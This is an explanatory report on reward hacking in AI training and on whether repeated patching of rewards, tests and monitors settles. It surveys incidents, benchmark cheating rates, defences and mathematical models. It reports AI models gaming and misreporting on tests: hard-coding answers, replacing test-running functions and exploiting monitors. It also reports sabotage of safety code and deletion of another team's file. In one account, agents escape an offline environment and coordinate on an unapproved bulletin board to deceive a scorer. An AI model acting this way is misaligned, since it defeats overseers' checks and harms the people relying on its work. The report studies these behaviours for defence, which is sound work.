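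OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and so had a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the model because users in the trial seemed to like it. A trial that relies on users' immediate reactions is poorly suited to finding a flaw in a reward based on the same reactions. Facebook made a similar mistake when it judged repairs to its engagement metric by their effect on engagement.

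OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. The company said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions before release, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when other metrics looked good.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for flattery during training and used the score as a reward signal. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6% for GPT-5. This patch can reduce only the flattery that the scoring detects.

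The counting rule gives two rounds for this case, the rollback and the new training signal.

### Cheating rates across models

When models are trained to write code, the reward usually comes from tests, and models learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. In February 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that worked only for particular test cases, which it had learned to do through reward hacking in RL. Three months later, the company's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* reported that this kind of hard-coding had fallen on average by 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4 on its reward hacking evaluations. A simple instruction not to cheat also worked much better on the new models than on Sonnet 3.7.

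These figures are comparable because Anthropic gave the old and new models the same evaluations, but rates from different tests can't be compared this way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On another company's test, the newer Claude Opus 5 cheated 14.1% of the time. That test may simply offer more chances to cheat, so the two Claude figures don't show that Anthropic's models got much worse.

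The second figure comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on 1 December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
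| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

There are 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%. This makes small differences unreliable, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Opus 5's rate is well outside that range, so Opus 5.5 probably does cheat less. The even larger fall between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models is harder to interpret because Google uses the name Flash for its smaller, faster models.

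Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

The spread suggests that current methods can produce models that rarely cheat on tests like these, although it doesn't show which patches are responsible. A model with a low rate on one test may still cheat elsewhere. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

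### Beam's layered defences

Reflection AI, one of the two companies behind SWE-Bench Pro V2, published an unusually detailed account of its defences in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Reflection reports that it trained Beam, an open-weight model for coding and other agent work, on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks.

Three defences apply when Beam attempts a software task. The grader tests the submitted change in a separate environment, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Reflection also removed later versions of the code from each project's history to prevent the leak that had affected SWE-bench. Finally, an AI judge reads the verifier and every submission that passes, and any submission it classes as a successful hack receives no reward.

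The first two patches are structural, and they don't prevent exploits inside the submitted code, such as a table of expected answers. The judge is meant to catch these, but it will miss some, and even rare misses add up in large-scale training. If one attempt in 10,000 earned a reward through an undetected exploit, 100 million attempts would include 10,000 rewarded exploits.

Reflection therefore also tried to remove exploitable tasks before training. It kept nearly one million of several million tasks of all kinds. Two AI judges checked the software tasks for the kinds of fault that had undermined SWE-bench. One looked for tests that rejected reasonable solutions, sometimes by writing such a solution and running it. The other looked for tests that were too weak. It listed the requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tried to pass them with incomplete code, using only what an ordinary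 solver could know.

For some artificial tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working project and the model had to rebuild it. A leftover copy of the feature would reveal the answer, so Reflection scanned for copies and had other agents try to find and use them. The verifier for these tasks also rejected unauthorised changes to the settings that select and load tests. Those settings are closely related to the nine-line file used to defeat SWE-bench Verified.

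For command-line tasks, one check required that a script that did nothing score zero in all five runs. An attacking agent with a list of known exploits then tried to get full marks for inadequate work, and Reflection discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

Deleting a task is simpler than patching its verifier, and it can't cause the verifier to reject honest work. It makes sense for a company with millions of spare tasks, but a benchmark with 89 tasks would soon run out. Deleting tasks may also give the model less practice at kinds of work that are hard to check.

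Reflection kept removing tasks when new exploits appeared during training. The company reports that the task pool shrank over time and converged on the best quality it could reach. This fits the weakest sense of convergence, in which nobody is finding new exploits. Reflection does not report how many hacks its judge caught on software tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much each defence contributed.

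### What a model learns from an exploit

Reflection's defences are all meant to prevent exploits from earning a reward. Another kind of remedy is meant to change what the model learns from exploits that still succeed. This matters because what it learns can affect its behaviour on other tasks. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only to game programming tests, the rate at which it gave in to users rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it had received no reward for flattery.

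Anthropic found more serious effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's RL that were known to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave more in other tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

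Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations was less effective, because the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

In the most surprising remedy, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions during training that presented reward hacking as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. The likely explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to break rules more generally, while one that has permission does not. Anthropic calls the method inoculation prompting. It limits the damage from exploits that developers have missed, but it does not make the model better at the task. According to Faisal, research that Anthropic published in August 2026 again found that models that learned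 to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

An experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared several remedies for cheating in one environment. The model had to solve programming problems, but its code could replace the function that ran the tests. Without any remedy, it discovered this within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating on 79% of problems. To counter this, the researchers used a monitor to flag suspected cheating, then either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts or left those attempts out of training.

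| Monitor | Response to flagged attempts | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Always right | Penalty | About 0% |
| Always right | Leave out | 0.9% |
| Right 90% of the time | Penalty | 15% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | Penalty | 0% |

The classifier did better than the 90% monitor, even though the classifier was right only about 80% of the time during training. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the 15% is due to one run in which the model learned to cheat. With a perfect monitor, the model solved more problems than a copy trained without the loophole. Inaccurate monitors made the model worse at coding because they also punished or discarded honest work.

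Leaving out a flagged attempt only withholds its reward, whereas a large enough penalty teaches the model to avoid the exploit. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, the monitor catches 80% of exploits, and each caught exploit loses 1 point. An exploit then earns 1 − 0.8, or 0.2 points on average. An honest attempt that fails earns nothing, so on problems the model can't solve, training still favours the exploit. The penalty would have to exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25 points, to reverse this.

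Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection in the Qwen experiment, and the results varied widely between runs. This does not contradict Anthropic's findings, because the Qwen experiment measured whether cheating continued after the special instruction was removed, while Anthropic's main concern was other misconduct.

Monitors can also use what models write as they work. Thaman, quoted by MIRI, found that the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of cases. However, training against a monitor can teach a model to exploit the monitor.

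Agents can also learn exploits from each other after training. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads when agents can see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Fewer cheated when the cheat was marked as rejected, but most still did. When the rejection came from an AI reviewer, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

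## Mathematical conditions for repeated patching to settle

Some patching cycles in these experiments levelled off at a low rate of exploitation, but in others attackers were still finding new exploits at the end. A simple model helps explain the difference, though it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented.

### A stock of open exploits

Suppose a metric has R open exploits. In each round λ new ones appear, perhaps because the operator has added a feature, and patches then close a share p of all the open ones. The number left is

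R(t+1) = (R(t) + λ)(1 − p)

If there are 40 exploits at the start, p = 0.3 and no new ones appear, about 2.3 remain after eight rounds (40 × 0.7⁸). If three new ones appear each round (λ = 3), the number remaining after each round settles at λ(1 − p)/p = 7. Each round then starts with seven exploits, three new ones bring the total to ten, and patching closes three. Better patching lowers the settled number (to 2 if p = 0.6) but can't bring it to zero while new exploits keep appearing. The cycle therefore converges only to a stable rate of exploits, which the operator may tolerate.

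The model also assumes that all exploits are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 20 of the 40 are easy, with a 55% chance of closure in each round, and 20 are hard, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%.

| Round | Equal exploits, none new | Equal exploits, three new per round | Half easy, half hard, none new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 28 | 30.1 | 28 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
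| 8 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

If no new exploits appear, the equal and mixed stocks look the same after one round. In the eighth round, the operator closes about 1.0 exploits from the equal stock and 0.7 from the mixed one, a difference too small to notice, yet the mixed stock has almost six times as many exploits open. The equal stock falls below one open exploit after 11 rounds, and the mixed stock after 59.

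### Security flaws in OpenBSD

Software security offers a test of this idea because programmers have decades of dated records of flaws. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* examined 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. The study traced each flaw to the version that introduced it and found that 87 were already present in the May 1998 version, where the study began. Those 87 come from a fixed stock, as in the model with λ = 0, and the other 53 arrived with later code.

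Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the estimated rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day. But half of the original flaws that people reported had survived for at least 2.6 years.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven standard models of how the discovery rate declines. Exponential models, which describe a stock of flaws that are all equally hard to find, did not fit. Only Musa's logarithmic model, in which the rate falls ever more slowly, fit acceptably. In that model, the rate roughly halved during the study but would take about another 14 years to halve again. An estimated 67.6% of the original flaws had already been reported under this model, which implies that about 40 remained.

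The rate of discovery also depends on how many people look for flaws and how skilled they are, and Ozment and Schechter could not correct for either. Reports could have fallen partly because people lost interest. The result may not apply to other software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla had studied four other operating systems and could not rule out that flaws turn up at a constant rate over long periods.

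Later data support the long tail. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and found that known flaws per line of code kept falling. Half of the flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth more than seven years. New code did not become reliably safer, so λ did not shrink to zero.

In the mathematical model, a stronger attacker is more likely to find each hard exploit, so the operator suddenly has many more to patch. In 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, now patched. The flaw may date from slightly after the May 1998 version, but it had survived decades of human inspection.

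### Refitting a model to people who react to it

The stock model ignores how optimisers react to a patch. An operator can retrain a spam filter on last month's spam, but spammers then change their methods. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which such retraining settles. In the paper, θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data people produce in response. In each round, the operator picks the settings with the lowest average error on the data people produced in response to the previous settings.

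Three quantities decide the outcome. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people react: if the settings change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε on average. The smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the error curve changes when either the settings or the data change by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the error curve bends upwards, so a large γ means that the best setting stands out clearly. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

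ε < γ/β

At the stable point, retraining leaves the settings unchanged. Each round shrinks the distance to that point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

Suppose a search engine estimates the length of a typical page and favours pages of about that length. Writers would average 500 words a page if they ignored the engine, but they add ε words of padding for each word in its current estimate. If the error is half the squared difference between a page's length and the estimate, then β and γ are both 1, so ε must be below 1 for the estimates to settle. With ε = 0.5, the estimates run 500, 750, 875, 937.5 and approach 1,000. With ε = 1.2, they run 500, 1,100, 1,820, 2,684 and keep growing.

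Retraining can also fail by cycling rather than diverging. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, recast here as fraud, fraudsters use a trick whenever the operator's estimate of its frequency is below one half, and drop it otherwise. The operator sees the trick everywhere and raises the estimate to 1. The fraudsters drop it, the operator lowers the estimate to 0, and the trick returns. No stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such sudden reactions are common, because many decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

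Perdomo and colleagues proved that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for any ε of γ/β or more there are cases in which retraining never settles. Retraining can still settle in some cases that don't meet the condition. In a simulation based on 18,357 people's credit records, loan applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and didn't settle when it was large. Only ε = 0.01 met the condition, but retraining apparently also settled at some higher values.

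Some of the data may not react to the model, and data can also change for outside reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) accounts for both. It finds that if a share α of the data never reacts, the limit on ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β), so it doubles when half the data never reacts. But outside changes also move the stable point, so the operator may have to keep adjusting the model to follow it.

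### Why a stable point can be a bad one

In the converging example, the search engine ends up with an accurate estimate of 1,000 words, but half of each page is padding. The error measures only how well the engine predicts page length, so retraining to reduce it won't necessarily make pages more useful.

A stable point may not have the lowest possible prediction error. Each round of retraining treats people's current behaviour as fixed, so it ignores whether a different model would make their behaviour more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and best settings are close together if reactions are weak enough. With stronger reactions, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point has the highest error once ε exceeds half of γ/β. Retraining is still certain to converge while ε is below γ/β, so between these two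 values it converges to the worst setting in this example.

### Rewards that no policy can hack

Another approach is to look for a reward with no exploits. Skalse and colleagues call a reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. They proved that if an AI may use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score, which are useless for training.

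The cleaning robot's reward for the attic and the bedroom was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, 90% of the time, and another cleans the attic 80% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first earns a higher average reward, 0.9 to 0.8, even though it gives the owner only 0.9 clean rooms on average and the second gives 1.8.

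The general argument is similar. Suppose a robot chooses between the best policy and the worst by flipping a weighted coin. For any other policy, some weight gives the same true reward as that policy, and some weight gives the same measured reward. If these two weights differ, a coin weighted halfway between them produces a mixture that ranks above the policy on one reward and below it on the other. A measured reward is therefore unhackable only if the two weights are equal for every policy, which means it ranks all policies correctly.

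Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because the same result applies to them. Useful unhackable rewards always exist for a finite set of policies, but a language model has infinitely many possible policies because its word probabilities can be adjusted continuously.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because some policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, in which a reward is hackable only if optimising it gives a worse true result than some existing policy, so an imperfect reward could still count as unhackable.

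### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang reach a pessimistic conclusion without considering every possible policy. Their main result uses four axioms: work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the AI responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited. They also assume that each quality improves with effort, but at a diminishing rate.

The AI then divides its effort as if each quality had the following weight:

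measured quality: a × r + (1 − a) × w

unmeasured quality: (1 − a) × w

Here *w* is the quality's importance to the developer, *r* is its weight in the reward, and *a* is the "alignment gap", the extent to which the AI follows the reward rather than the developer's goals. Unmeasured qualities lose a fraction *a* of their proper weight, while measured ones lose less or even gain, so the AI shifts effort away from the unmeasured qualities.

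Suppose work has two qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the AI has 10 units of effort. Spending 5 units on each gives the highest total value, 4.47. If the evaluation covers only one quality, with w = r = 1 and a = 0.5, the AI spends 8 units on that quality and 2 on the other, and the total value falls by 5% to 4.24. With a = 0.1, the loss is 0.14%.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a is above zero. If a is zero, the AI divides its effort perfectly even if the evaluation covers almost nothing. Wang and Huang present their axioms as undeniable, but the alignment gap comes from this further assumption about how the AI behaves. The assumption is reasonable for today's models, but it means that the size of the gap has to be measured and doesn't follow from incomplete evaluation alone.

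The second result concerns AI agents with many tools. There can be one quality to check for each tool and one for each pair of tools, so an agent with 10 tools has up to 10 + 45 = 55 and an agent with 20 tools has up to 20 + 190 = 210. If a developer checks 40 qualities for the first agent and 80 for the second, coverage of these maximums falls from 73% to 38%. Coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless the evaluation budget grows with the square of that number.

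The AI's incentives depend on which qualities affect the score, and a single test of the finished work can depend on all these qualities at once. Wang and Huang answer this objection by saying that one score carries only one dimension of information. Yet a single score would reward every quality correctly if it equalled the developer's true valuation. Real tests fall well short of this, but they needn't check each pair of tools separately.

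The theory also covers only one period with a fixed evaluation, and Wang and Huang leave a repeated version to future work. Their theory shows why some loss remains after any patch, but not whether the loss shrinks from one patch to the next.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied the repeated case directly. Their method, preference-based reward repair, starts with a reward that a person has written and a reference policy, which may be a simple rule or an older system. Each round has four steps:

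1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run both this policy and the reference policy, and ask a judge which of two runs is better.
3. Learn a correction from all the judgements so far and add it to the original reward.
4. Train again on the corrected reward.

The correction should stay close to zero wherever the original reward ranked two runs correctly. Where it ranked them wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one. This suits exploits, which usually earn too much reward. The bias toward small, downward corrections fades over the rounds in case it is mistaken.

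Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. Roughly, if the reference were better, the judgements would have shown it, and the corrected reward would no longer favour the current policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop changing or that it will be close to the best possible. If the reference policy is poor, a policy that matches or beats it may still be poor. A separate proof limits the total loss over time, but only for a version with additional exploration, which the researchers did not test.

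They tested the method in four simulations with known faults. In a traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramp so that no other cars could join the motorway. The other simulations involved lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses for diabetes, and a robot that could make dry tomatoes look watered.

The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy in all four simulations. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and it also worked with a random reference policy. In three of the simulations, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round. Each result is an average of only three training runs.

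In the diabetes simulation, training for longer on the final repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The judgements came from the simulations' true rewards with some random error, whereas the proof requires judges who never make mistakes.

### Assumptions that fail in deployed systems

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always provokes the same reaction. But cheat sellers and spammers learn from earlier rounds, so an operator who returns to an old detector will face better-prepared opponents. AI developers also replace their models with more capable ones, which can exploit a verifier that was safe against the previous generation.

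Reactions are often abrupt as well. On KernelBench, a false ninefold speed-up triggers no warning but an elevenfold one does, so a small change in the threshold can change which exploits are worth using. The error curves of large neural networks generally aren't strongly convex either. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails. Retraining can still settle without that guarantee. The four-round experiment with small reward models levelled off although it used neural networks.

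Wang and Huang's proofs assume that the AI can't alter its evaluation, but models have overwritten timers and replaced test programs. They conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into weakening the evaluation. Greater capability could then leave the developer worse off.

For reward repair, the least realistic assumption is that an error-free judge compares every possible run of the two policies. A language model can write far too many different answers to compare them all. Developers do usually have a reference policy, the model already in use, but an unreliable judge can make the comparison with it misleading. When OpenAI tested its flattering update to GPT-4o, the small share of users who tried it seemed to prefer it to the existing version.
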